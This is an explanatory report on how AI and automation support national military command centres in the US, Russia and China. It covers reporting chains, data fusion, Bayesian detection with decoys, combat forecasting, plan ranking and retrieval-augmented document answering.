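# How AI is used in national military command-and-control centres

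## What is a national military command centre, and what does it do?

A national military command centre is the permanently staffed headquarters that serves a country's highest military and political leaders. Its officers gather reports from the country's forces, maintain one picture of where those forces are and what is happening around them, and pass the leaders' orders down. The United States runs its centre inside the Pentagon, and Russia opened a new one in Moscow in December 2014. China's centre serves the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs and which commands the armed forces. All three countries want artificial intelligence (AI) to take over part of the work, such as sorting reports, finding objects in satellite images and drafting plans.

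Much of this activity is secret. Outsiders learn about it mainly from published laws and regulations, official statements, and analysts who study them. The United States publishes far more than Russia or China, so the best-documented procedures are American.

### Command, control and the levels of war

Command and control (C2) is the authority to direct forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders exercise it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) follows NATO in also defining the two words separately. Command is the authority of a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate or borrowed organisation does, and it includes responsibility for putting orders into effect. For example, a regional commander might control a visiting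 warship's air-defence work without commanding the ship.

The UK Ministry of Defence lists several reasons commanders need C2, including to share awareness, allocate resources, assess progress and change plans. Software can help with each of these without holding any authority. The ministry aims to make British C2 "artificial intelligence-enabled" by about 2030.

Military writers usually divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, national leaders decide what a war is for and what to spend on it. At the tactical level, units fight. At the operational level, between the two, joint commanders and their staffs "plan, conduct and sustain military operations", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Publication (JDP) 01* (2014). The operational level is the newest. The Australian Army Research Centre says that strategy and tactics were enough when a nation fielded a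 single army and fought its battles one after another, and it still regards the operational level as largely a convention that complex wars made useful. A national command centre works at the strategic level, though most of what reaches it starts with a tactical unit.

### One report up, one order down

If drones attack a US air base abroad in peacetime, the Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026) requires the first base or wing commander who learns of the attack to report it. The commander must do so even if the news is already being passed on through another channel, and may not delay the report to gather more information. Trained controllers in the base's command post help the commander check the event against a list of reportable incidents. An incident of national interest requires a report with the code word "Pinnacle". The controllers type this report into a chatroom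 that the base shares with the National Military Command Center (NMCC) on the military's secret network. They then immediately telephone the operations directorate of the Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior military officer, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

They have 15 minutes from the incident to do this, or five if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. A fuller written message goes to the Joint Staff and the Air Force's own watch cell within the hour. The cell's staff alert the service's leaders and any regional command concerned, and check whether the event belongs in a higher category. Senior leaders can also demand a "storyboard", a supplementary account that the unit must post within four hours. The report reaches the Chairman and the Secretary of Defense, who now also uses the title Secretary of War, through the NMCC. The operations directorate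 gives the national leadership its detailed operational briefings, according to an archived description of the Joint Staff's *J-3 Operations*.

Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 3504.2A* (2013), an order still in force, a unit sends reports of clear national interest straight to the NMCC and all others to the operations centre of its service or regional command. Staff there read the reports and forward to the NMCC any that turn out to matter nationally. Which reports reach the leaders therefore depends on two human judgements, one at the unit and one at the intermediate headquarters.

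The rules also favour speed over completeness. Watch cells must not delay a report over grammar, follow-up messages contain only new facts, and a unit that finds a mistake sends a corrected copy. Any program that reads these reports has to handle early messages that are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

If the president decides to send fighter aircraft to the region, the order goes to the Secretary of Defense and then to the head of a combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters responsible for all American forces in a region or for a function such as transport. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this chain, which Congress has fixed in law. The combatant commander passes the order to the component command that manages the aircraft in that region, and that command passes it to a wing. If the aircraft do not yet belong to the combatant command,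 the civilian head of the Air Force is responsible to the secretary for supplying them.

The Chairman is outside this chain of command. Under the United States Code's *Role of Chairman of Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), the president may direct that orders and replies pass through the Chairman, but this gives the Chairman no power to command. Nuclear orders follow a more direct route. Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the communications network described in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* carries the decision from the president to the NMCC and then to the forces that hold the weapons. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that a second centre, at Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, also sends emergency messages to missile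 silos, bombers and submarines.

### The standing jobs in peace and war

The NMCC's staff spend most of an ordinary day keeping watch. They follow the state of nuclear forces and any conventional operations under way, and support the president, the secretary and the Chairman daily. Combatant commands test the flow of information with mock incidents, in which a unit has 20 minutes to get a simulated report through.

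Reporting on readiness is slower. An American situation report describes in narrative form whether a unit can still do what its plans require. It must arrive by 08:00 Greenwich time, with information current at 06:00, unless a higher headquarters sets another time. Senior officers use Russia's National Defence Management Centre (NDMC) to monitor spending and the upkeep of buildings as well as training and readiness, according to Waller and Gorenburg (2024) in *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces*, a study for the American research organisation CNA.

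Warning of an attack has a stricter procedure. The Department of Defense divides it into four steps:

1. In surveillance, satellites and radars detect an event and send in their data.
2. In correlation, staff and systems combine those data with intelligence.
3. In warning, automated displays show the event while officers confirm it by voice with the sensor sites.
4. In assessment, a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

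For North America, that commander heads NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. The procedure uses two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared, so one faulty sensor is less likely to raise a false nuclear alarm. The president, the secretary and the Chairman then receive the assessment in an emergency conference call. This process has used automation for decades, but a named officer makes the final judgement.

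Command centres also connect the armed forces with the rest of the government in a crisis. Waller and Gorenburg report that during the Syrian civil war, Russia's National Defence Management Centre (NDMC) linked the defence ministry, the forces in Syria and the political leadership in the Kremlin. Russian defence planning also requires the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body, to work with the security service, the interior ministry and the emergencies ministry. In the United States, much of this communication concerns disasters. For example, a base commander who sends troops to help civilians in an emergency must report it within two hours.

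All of these jobs continue in war, though some change form. An American unit sends an urgent report of the first hostile act in a confrontation, then includes later attacks and losses in its situation reports. Centres also take on new jobs. In a major war, the NDMC takes charge of nearly all of the government's internal security operations. American staffs assess damage after strikes, and they must be ready to hand nuclear command to airborne command posts if an enemy destroys the fixed centres. One of these aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes.

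A state can choose whether to make its military command centre permanent. In *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, Christian Wirth (2025) of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs explains that before the reforms that began in 2015, China's armed forces had no standing organisation to plan and direct operations at the strategic or operational level. They were to create one only when war came. Wirth counts this among the three core problems that the reforms had to solve.

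### Centres that command and centres that inform

The NMCC mainly informs the people who command and relays their decisions. Its staff work for a Chairman who does not command any forces. The NDMC is closer to command. It belongs to the General Staff, whose chief shares command authority over all the armed forces with the defence minister and the president. The General Staff directs Russia's strategic forces itself, oversees the regional headquarters that direct the rest, and runs its C2 through the NDMC. Waller and Gorenburg found little public information about how the centre has performed in the war against Ukraine.

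China's joint operations command centre serves the Central Military Commission (CMC), which has full command of the armed forces. Five theatre commands sit below the CMC, each with operational control over the army, navy, air force and conventional missile units in its area. Wirth says decisions are extremely concentrated in Xi's hands, which pushes responsibility upwards at every level.

This difference affects what new software can do. A program that ranks incoming reports at the NMCC changes what American leaders know, but an order still has to pass through the secretary and a combatant commander. In Moscow or Beijing, the same program would run in the same centre as the people who can issue the order. The difference is one of degree, because an American president can also reach a combatant commander within minutes of seeing something on a screen.

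### Two kinds of oversight

"Oversight" has two meanings in this field, and writers often switch between them. The first is the centre's monitoring of its own forces. Under the United States Code, the secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but this task also gives the Chairman no authority to command them. Readiness reports and the shared picture of the situation support this internal oversight.

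The second is oversight from outside the centre by legislatures, courts, auditors and journalists, whose access varies. The US Congress sets the chain of command in law and controls funding, but the Congressional Research Service found no publicly accessible way for Congress to track the combatant commands' spending directly. Congress also takes no part in reviewing the classified plan that assigns each command its missions, although the Pentagon is supposed to notify it of significant changes. In China, by contrast, Xi's reforms placed the military's discipline inspectors, auditors and legal affairs body under the CMC, so they answer to Xi, who also commands the forces they oversee.

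Better software tends to strengthen internal oversight because it shows the centre more of what its forces are doing. It helps outsiders oversee the centre only if someone keeps records of how the staff used it and lets outsiders read them.

### Automation before machine learning

The wish for one automated picture at the centre dates from the 1950s. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was an American air-defence system built to counter Soviet bombers. Its computers turned radar readings into aircraft tracks on operators' screens, and what Cortino and Murphy call "one of the first computer networks" linked the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. By 1957 the Soviet Union had developed a missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes and that the Arctic warning radars of the day could not detect.

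The World-Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) followed in the 1960s. It had the wider purpose of connecting national leaders with forces everywhere, and it came after the Air Force and the Navy had built incompatible systems that could reach only their own units, according to a country profile from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). Its successor, the Global Command and Control System, debuted in August 1996, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2012, under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3115.01* (2012), the combatant commands were using that family of systems to feed a global common operational picture, a shared, continually updated display of where forces are and what is happening. The services therefore had trouble sharing data long before anyone proposed applying AI to the problem.

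### What the AI terms mean

In systems like SAGE, programmers wrote the rules that turned a radar reading into a track. Machine learning replaces much of that rule-writing with examples. Engineers give a program many inputs, often with the correct answers attached, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers come close to the correct ones. It can then process new inputs, and it does so more accurately the more they resemble the examples. This is hard to achieve in war because the enemy deliberately changes its equipment and behaviour.

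Computer vision is machine learning applied to images and video. A typical system draws a box around part of a satellite photograph, attaches a label such as "aircraft" and gives a confidence score. The score is the program's own estimate and can be high even when the label is wrong. After the attack on the air base, such a system could help analysts count damaged aircraft.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It produces whole passages by repeating that step, and further training makes it useful for searching, summarising, drafting and answering questions. An LLM could merge a dozen follow-up reports from the base into one paragraph for the morning briefing. It could also just as fluently write that a squadron had reported when it had not.

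A decision-support system is any software, from a fuel calculator to an LLM, that informs or advises a commander, who keeps the formal authority to decide. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for US commands, is a current example. For the fighters, such a system might list three bases that could receive them and rank the bases by flying time and fuel. The commander can reject the ranking, but may never learn of a fourth base that the software left out.

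## How are reports and sensor data turned into one picture of the situation?

Before software can rank bases for fighters, staff must work out where the bases, the fighters and the enemy are. That information reaches a headquarters from many sources, in different formats and at different times, and some of it conflicts. Data fusion combines these reports into one estimate of what is where.

The most detailed public rules for this work are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008). The rules are old, but the system is still the Pentagon's official source for the global common operational picture under the Joint Chiefs' *Operating Policy* (2024).

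### Collecting reports and converting them

Data enter the American picture in five ways:

- Surveillance sensors, such as radars, detect objects automatically.
- Friendly units carry devices that transmit their position or status.
- Other databases send in their records.
- Staff type in facts from situation reports and readiness reports.
- Intelligence agencies broadcast what their own sensors have collected.

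Typing in data is the Joint Chiefs' last choice because it takes staff time and usually adds a delay. They allow it because some units have no automatic link.

Sensors also leave gaps. One satellite in low orbit passes over a given airfield about once a day, according to Defense One (2025). Companies reduce the gap by flying more satellites. In an interview with the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), the chief executive of Maxar Intelligence, which sells satellite images, expected its enlarged fleet to photograph more than 6 million square kilometres a day and some places up to 15 times a day. Six million square kilometres is about 4% of the world's land, so someone has to choose where to look, and an area that appears empty on the map may simply not have been photographed.

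The next step is to put everything into one format. Many American operations centres still do this by hand. *Defense Command and Control* (GAO, 2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read several systems on several displays and retype the data into another system. They do this partly because the systems have different formats and secrecy levels. Some contractors also use proprietary interfaces, which make it harder for the government to connect programs. A retired Air Force colonel quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Intelligence Agencies Think They Can Finally Build a Common Picture* recalled commanders making decisions using six to 13 separate displays.

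Instead of people retyping the data, a small program for each source converts it to a standard format. The American rules prescribe one reference system for map positions, one set of symbols and one clock, Greenwich time. Conversion mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to spot. An airliner covers about 15 kilometres a minute, so a one-minute clock error puts it about 15 kilometres from its true position.

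### A shared model of units, places and events

If one database lists tanks and another lists battalions, they need a shared data model as well as a common format. The model defines which kinds of things the database can contain and how they relate to each other. The American picture has two basic kinds of things, tracks and units. A track is a single thing, such as an aircraft, a ship, a missile or the location of a radar transmitter. A unit is a group of people, vehicles and weapons.

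Newer designs attach much more information to each entry. In the object-based approach described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, a single digital object holds everything known about a tank, including its weapons, armour and electronic signature. Events can be stored the same way. After the drone attack on the air base, the database would hold one event linked to a place (the base), a unit (the wing), a time and every report about the attack. If a later message reports that two aircraft were damaged, the software should update that event rather than record a second attack.

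Agreeing on such a model is as much an organisational problem as a technical one. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main producer of military intelligence, said in March 2025 that the agencies had twice failed to build a common intelligence picture and were trying a third time. An intelligence picture covers what is known about an enemy unit, while an operational picture is closer to a map of where everyone is. Ryckman blamed the failures partly on each agency starting from its own contribution, which resulted in several rival pictures.

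### Deciding whether two reports concern the same object

When a ship's radar and an aircraft both report a vessel near the same strait, the staff must decide whether there are one or two vessels. Specialists call this data association or correlation. The software first checks whether a report belongs to a track it already holds, a step that *On BMD Target Tracking* (Serakos, 2014) explains for American missile defence. The software projects each track forward to the time of the new report and discards impossible matches, such as one that would require a truck to have driven 300 kilometres in an hour.

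The software then scores the remaining matches. According to *NavEYE* (2026), a paper on ship sensors, it can compare radar contacts with the positions that ships broadcast, using distance, bearing, speed and course. The best match for one report may rule out the best match for another, so programs usually look for the best overall set of matches. The 2018 survey *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* calls this an assignment problem.

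New reports need to be matched to known vehicles as a set, rather than one pair at a time. Suppose two trucks were last seen at kilometres 10 and 13 of a road, and new reports put trucks at kilometres 8 and 11. The closest pair is 10 and 11, but matching those first means the other truck moved 5 kilometres, from 13 to 8, for a combined distance of 6 kilometres. Matching 10 with 8 and 13 with 11 reduces the combined distance to 4 kilometres and gives a simpler explanation, that both trucks drove 2 kilometres in the same direction.

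The software can show commanders an enemy force that does not exist by wrongly splitting one battalion into two, or drop a battalion from the map by wrongly merging it with another.

### Tracking objects and showing them

Once the software has matched the reports, it combines them into one position. A simple method is to take an average that gives more weight to the more certain sensor. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a study of connected cars, describes an average in which each sensor's weight is inversely proportional to its uncertainty. If one sensor puts a vehicle at kilometre 10.0 and another, with a quarter of the uncertainty, puts it at 10.5, the combined estimate is 10.4.

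Between reports, the software can only estimate where the object has gone, and the estimate gets worse with time. The Joint Chiefs' 2008 standards therefore set a desired maximum age for each kind of track, such as three minutes for aircraft and 15 minutes for friendly surface ships. The limit for hostile ships and hostile land units was 24 hours, so a map could meet the standard while showing an enemy battalion where it had been a day earlier.

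Staff at task forces, service headquarters and intelligence centres then combine their local data and send them to a fusion centre at the combatant command. Each combatant command passes its picture to US Strategic Command, which has managed the global version since 2006 and distributes it to users such as the National Military Command Center (NMCC). Staff filter the data along the way, so the NMCC does not receive everything that the lower headquarters hold. A software upgrade in 2024 raised the number of moving objects the system can follow from thousands to nearly a million, according to *DISA C2 Upgrade Dramatically Expands Target Tracking*, published by AFCEA, a trade association for military communications.

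Standard symbols make the map quick to read but can hide differences in data quality. A symbol based on a two-second-old radar reading can look like one that a clerk typed in from last night's report. Under the 2008 rules, the officers who manage tracks are therefore expected to know how old the data are and to tell their commanders.

The same officers correct the picture. Normally only the headquarters that reported a track may delete it or merge it with another. The track manager at the combatant command, and at some designated sites, can overrule that headquarters if there is enough evidence of an error. The restriction matters because the network copies changes to other headquarters, so one careless deletion could remove a real ship from many screens.

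### Where machine learning helps

Machine learning can help with most of these steps. Its best-known use is finding objects in images and video. The Maven Smart System applies computer vision to live satellite and drone feeds, and a person checks the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research organisation CSIS.

A signal-analysis model compares the frequency and timing of a radar's pulses with recordings from known radars to suggest the radar's type. It may fail when an enemy changes the radar's settings or switches on a radar that nobody has recorded.

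Anomaly detection software learns what is normal, such as the usual number of trucks at a port on a weekday, and flags large deviations, so it does not need a list of targets. It cannot determine whether extra trucks are carrying ammunition or civilian goods.

Language models can turn written reports into database entries by picking out the unit, place, time and event. This could replace much of the typing that the Joint Chiefs want to avoid, but small errors matter. For example, the model must not record that a battalion has reached a town if it only expects to arrive on Tuesday.

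Software can also rank reports to show analysts which to read first. Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian weapons analyst, told ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency, that such systems can tag reports and order them by relevance, timeliness and other factors. Analysts then look closely at selected cases and see only a summary of the rest. Dolintse thinks Ukrainian units very likely use parts of such systems, but the details are secret. Ranking saves time, but analysts may never read a report near the bottom of the list.

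Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, can also match reports to tracks. *NavEYE* notes that these methods need a lot of labelled data and computing power, which makes them hard to run in real time on a ship. A national centre can buy more computers, but thousands of correctly labelled examples of how an enemy will move in a future war are harder to get.

China's armed forces sought similar tools in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) identifies requests for data-fusion algorithms and for a system to correlate intelligence from several sources by target location. The requests don't show whether the military now uses such tools.

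### How much a detection is worth

A detector's flag is evidence, and how far to trust it depends partly on how rare the target is. Statisticians combine the two with a form of Bayes' theorem:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that an object is a target before the sensor looks at it. The likelihood ratio is the share of real targets that the sensor flags, divided by the share of other objects that it flags. The posterior odds are the odds that an object is a target after the sensor flags it.

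In an invented example, 200 of 1,000,000 objects are missile launchers, so the prior odds are 200 to 999,800, or about 1 to 5,000. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.005 = 190. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 190 to 5,000, so fewer than 4% of the flags are right. There are so many ordinary trucks and sheds that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

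A second sensor checks every flagged object. It finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other objects, so its likelihood ratio is 90. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the staff can multiply the odds again, this time by 90, and the share of launchers among objects flagged by both sensors rises to about 77%.

| Objects still under suspicion | Launchers | Other objects | Share that are launchers |
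|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any sensor | 200 | 999,800 | 0.02% |
| Flagged by the first sensor | 190 | about 5,000 | under 4% |
| Flagged by both sensors | 171 | about 50 | about 77% |
| Flagged by both, with 200 decoys present | 171 | about 221 | about 44% |

With the second check, the two sensors together miss 29 of the 200 launchers, and a commander who looks only at confirmed flags will not see them.

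The last row covers a case in which 200 of the other objects are decoys with the right shape and heat, and both sensors flag them as often as real launchers. About 171 decoys pass both checks. Yet the overall false-alarm rate rises only from 0.50% to 0.52% for the first sensor and from 1.00% to 1.02% for the second, so testing either sensor alone would reveal almost nothing about the problem.

But the sensors' errors now occur together. The second sensor wrongly confirms about 4% of the first sensor's false alarms instead of 1%, so its true likelihood ratio at that point is about 21, not 90. Software that still multiplies by 90 would display 77% confidence when the correct figure is 44%. An enemy can exploit this, but the same error can also happen by accident. If two headquarters pass on the same sighting, a program may count it as two independent confirmations. When engineers do not know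 how far two tracks share their errors, they can use covariance intersection, a more cautious method that does not assume independence.

Better prior information can help as much as another sensor. If the staff know that all 200 launchers are in an area with only 10,000 objects, the first detector produces about 49 false alarms, and nearly 80% of the objects it flags are launchers. But if that information is out of date, the staff will confidently search the wrong area.

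### Why data work dominates

CSIS reports that Drew Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it before they had tools such as the Maven Smart System. Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first to run Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind that system. His figures come from a remark in an interview, not a time study. He is also an interested party, because he founded the project and now runs a firm that sells AI strategy, according to the byline of *I helped build the Pentagon’s AI transformation* (2026).

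Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Both figures are for reviewing every image, though many show nothing of military interest. Maxar also benefits if people conclude that machines must review the images. A company representative told C4ISRNET that Maxar supplied Project Maven with both images and object-detection algorithms.

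Other evidence supports the general point, although neither number is a measurement. GAO's auditors described the retyping without using either number. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed their footage. Ryckman said that five years earlier he would have asked for more data, but by 2025 analysts were "swimming in data".

Automation also changes the data work but does not eliminate it. Engineers have to maintain a connection for every source, and one US regional command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024. If a supplier changes a date format or renames a field, someone has to notice and repair the connection.

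### What stays hard

Secrecy rules prevent a fully common picture. GAO found that overly restrictive classification was a significant obstacle to sharing command data, and officials could not name anyone working on a solution. The label NOFORN bars all foreign nationals from seeing a document, and staff find it difficult to remove even when sharing would serve American interests. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, but it cannot put them on one network unless they have agreed to share with each other. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found progress on sharing with partners, but no clear standards for judging when the Air Force's links to their networks would be ready. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon would connect many data stores rather than use a single one.

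Missing reports are harder to spot than wrong ones. Under the 2024 policy, the most important American sites must keep their part of the system running 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17.5 hours of unplanned failure a year. Losing tracks from a lower headquarters counts as a failure, as does a delay that makes the picture late or inaccurate. The site must report a failure within 10 minutes of discovering it. These rules help with broken links, but not when an enemy turns off its radars or a unit under attack has no time to report.

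Units also misreport. Some errors are honest, as in the first messages after an attack. Others arise because a commander may have an incentive to exaggerate enemy losses or hide a shortage of working vehicles. The temptation is greater when superiors use the same system to stay informed and to judge subordinates, as at Russia's National Defence Management Centre (NDMC), where senior officers monitor readiness and spending. Software can look for figures that do not fit, such as a unit that reports full readiness but has ordered no spare parts for months. This check fails if every source depends on the same false report.

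Old data can be the most dangerous because they may have been correct when someone entered them. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents. A preliminary US military inquiry traced the strike to outdated intelligence, according to Just Security. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target because it had once been part of the naval base next door. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used those data to create the target coordinates, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026).

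The people using the data could apparently tell that it was old. Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of speed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, the targeting process let officials continue past the alerts without a fresh check.

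## How do AI systems help a headquarters staff forecast, plan and write?

An accurate, up-to-date map shows only where forces are now. A commander also needs advice, such as how far a column will get by Friday, which plan to choose and what the order should say. This advice can be wrong even when the map is accurate, because it depends on assumptions about the future and on what the commander wants. Dolintse, the Ukrainian weapons analyst, told ArmyInform that basic decision-support systems sort and display data, while more advanced ones evaluate options and propose plans. Dolintse thinks the field is at a relatively early stage.

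### Forecasting pace, losses and supplies

Russian military writers want AI to forecast the depth and pace of an advance and the likely losses, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Staff would use these forecasts to develop courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. A program can make such forecasts by extending patterns in past data or by simulating the fighting.

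Many simulations build on the Lanchester equations, which date from the First World War. In their basic form, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

**blue losses per hour = r × red strength**

**red losses per hour = b × blue strength**

Here r and b measure how effective each side's shooters are. If they are equal, 1,000 blue soldiers who fight 800 red soldiers to the end will win with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 left. But if each red soldier is 1.6 times as effective, red wins with about 120 left. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the two sides' relative effectiveness, which someone has to estimate from earlier battles.

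There are few battles from which to estimate a combat model. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) lists tests on battles fought between 1618 and 1905, and on Kursk and the Ardennes in the Second World War. Most of these studies treated each army as if it had only one type of weapon. Past battles may also be a poor guide to future ones because, as *Characterising the Difference between Complex Adaptive and Conventional Combat Models* points out, technology and ways of fighting change. Simulation can produce thousands of extra cases, but they all follow the rules that the programmers chose.

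A long war produces more data, but the data may reflect how losses are reported as much as the fighting itself. *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models* (Teagan, 2025) applied five types of model to Russian losses in Ukraine that the website WarSpotting had confirmed from photographs and videos. For late 2025, a neural network predicted slightly more than 100 tank losses a month. The paper gives a simpler statistical model's prediction as about 65 in one place and 80–100 in another. One of the neural networks reproduced weekend lulls and Monday surges that reflected when people uploaded evidence. It also tended to underreact to sudden escalations, when a commander would most need a warning.

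Errors in one forecast can carry over into another. For example, a hypothetical brigade burns 40,000 litres of fuel a day and has to advance 60 kilometres. A forecast pace of 20 kilometres a day gives a fuel estimate of 120,000 litres, but if the brigade moves at half that pace, it will need 240,000.

### Generating plans and testing them

Planning software typically generates many candidate plans, simulates each one and ranks the results. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program developed at the Swedish Defence Research Agency that does this without a language model. The program works out where a defending force should place its platoons on Rådmansö, a Swedish peninsula, to stop 16 attacking platoons.

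Sixteen defending platoons can be arranged across 14 locations in about 2 quintillion ways. The program starts by simulating 256 varied arrangements. It then creates new ones by moving a platoon or combining two existing arrangements, keeps the best 256, and repeats until it stops finding improvements. For ten platoons, it simulated about 4,500 arrangements in under eight minutes.

In these simulations, seven well-placed platoons could stop the attack. But the attackers followed fixed routes, and the researchers ignored terrain and weather. They took the expected losses from US Army teaching tables. They also grouped similar plans and showed the best plan from each group, because a commander who sees only one recommendation can do little except accept or reject it.

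LLMs can make drafting a first plan much faster. One system, COA-GPT, takes a mission description in text or images and returns courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). But a plan that reads well may still be impossible to carry out, for example because it sends aircraft to fire at targets beyond their weapons' range.

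In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by dividing the work among several agents, which are programs that use an AI model to do part of a task. One agent proposes routes, another estimates success, losses and time, and a third writes timed actions for each aircraft. The system then checks the plan against fixed rules and returns it for repair if it breaks any of them.

The team, based mainly at Zhengzhou University in China, tested the system in a two-dimensional simulation of bombers and fighters attacking a defended command post. The full system succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 72% when a single LLM wrote the plan in one step. It lost an average of 1.33 aircraft, compared with 2.28 for the single LLM.

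The results depended strongly on the simulated enemy. In the harder scenario, plans written by the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time when a general-purpose LLM controlled the defence, but only 53% of the time against a model trained to predict the aircraft's movements.

Huang and colleagues also compared how an LLM, human experts and the simulation ranked seven plans. The experts' favourite came second in the simulation. The LLM and the simulation ranked the same plan first, but a plan that the LLM ranked fourth suffered severe losses in the simulation. The researchers treated the simulation's ranking as the most reliable, although nobody tested it against real operations.

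An enemy with more time can also find a better reply. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) used simple random methods, not an LLM, to generate plans for 50 invented scenarios. The friendly side won 92% of simulated battles when the enemy had one randomly chosen response, but 82% when the enemy could choose the best of eight. The team also found that a setting meant to change how the program framed a scenario had no effect on the plans. A planner who changed that setting and saw the same plan might have wrongly concluded that the plan was robust.

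### How the weights choose the winner

Software usually ranks plans by combining several results into one score. Vidra and colleagues give effectiveness a weight of 0.5, cost 0.3 and risk 0.2. These weights are a judgement about how much each factor matters, and changing them can change which plan ranks first.

In the invented example below, each plan is scored from 0 to 10, and higher is always better, so a high score for losses means few losses and a high score for risk means a low chance of disaster. Each of the last three columns weights one criterion at 0.6 and the other two at 0.2 each.

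| Plan | Speed | Losses | Risk | Total if speed matters most | Total if losses matter most | Total if risk matters most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack along the main road | 9 | 3 | 4 | **6.8** | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Attack from the side | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.0 | **7.6** | 6.4 |
| Wait for reinforcements | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4.4 | 6.4 | **7.2** |

Each plan wins once, although the forecasts never change. A small change in the weights can also change the winner. With weights of 0.20 for risk, 0.50 for speed and 0.30 for losses, the side attack leads by 6.4 to 6.2. Moving 0.05 from losses to speed puts the road attack ahead by 6.5 to 6.2.

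The Swedish program scores each plan by adding surviving enemy strength to 0.2 times the defender's losses, then subtracting 0.1 times the enemy's losses, and it picks the plan with the lowest score. Destroying one more unit of enemy strength improves the score by 1.1, while losing one unit of defending strength worsens it by only 0.2. The program would therefore pick a plan that destroys one extra enemy battalion even if the defender loses five more battalions of equal strength. This might suit a last line of defence but would be a terrible choice for a force that has to fight again next week. A commander needs to see the weights to know which situation the software is set up for.

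### Answering questions from documents

Staff also spend much of their time reading and writing. An LLM alone may not have seen this morning's orders or a headquarters' classified files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets it answer from a chosen store of documents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how developers usually prepare the store and explains that RAG reduces fabrication and lets users check an answer against its sources. Mistakes can still enter at every step:

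| Step | What the software does | How an unsupported statement can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Divides documents into short passages | A rule and its exception end up in different passages |
| Index | Turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning | An unusual abbreviation gets a misleading representation |
| Retrieve | Finds the passages closest in meaning to the question | The search returns a cancelled order or misses the current one |
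| Answer | Gives the question and passages to an LLM, which writes a reply | The LLM fills a gap with something from its training data |
| Cite | Links statements to documents | The link leads to a relevant document that does not support the statement |

In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested RAG systems on documents about military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering. They used LLMs to generate test questions and reference answers, and other LLM-based checks to filter the questions and grade the replies. No single LLM, indexing model or group of settings worked best for all three subjects, so a headquarters would need to test a system on its own files.

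Military vocabulary adds to the difficulty, because a general model might miss the doctrinal difference between commanding a unit and controlling it. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open-weight model trained on about 107 million tokens (words or word fragments) of American doctrine and other government documents, plus 255,000 question-and-answer pairs based on doctrine and defence news. The model performed strongly on the paper's test of defence knowledge, which used questions generated and filtered by AI models. The test did not measure whether the model helped a working staff.

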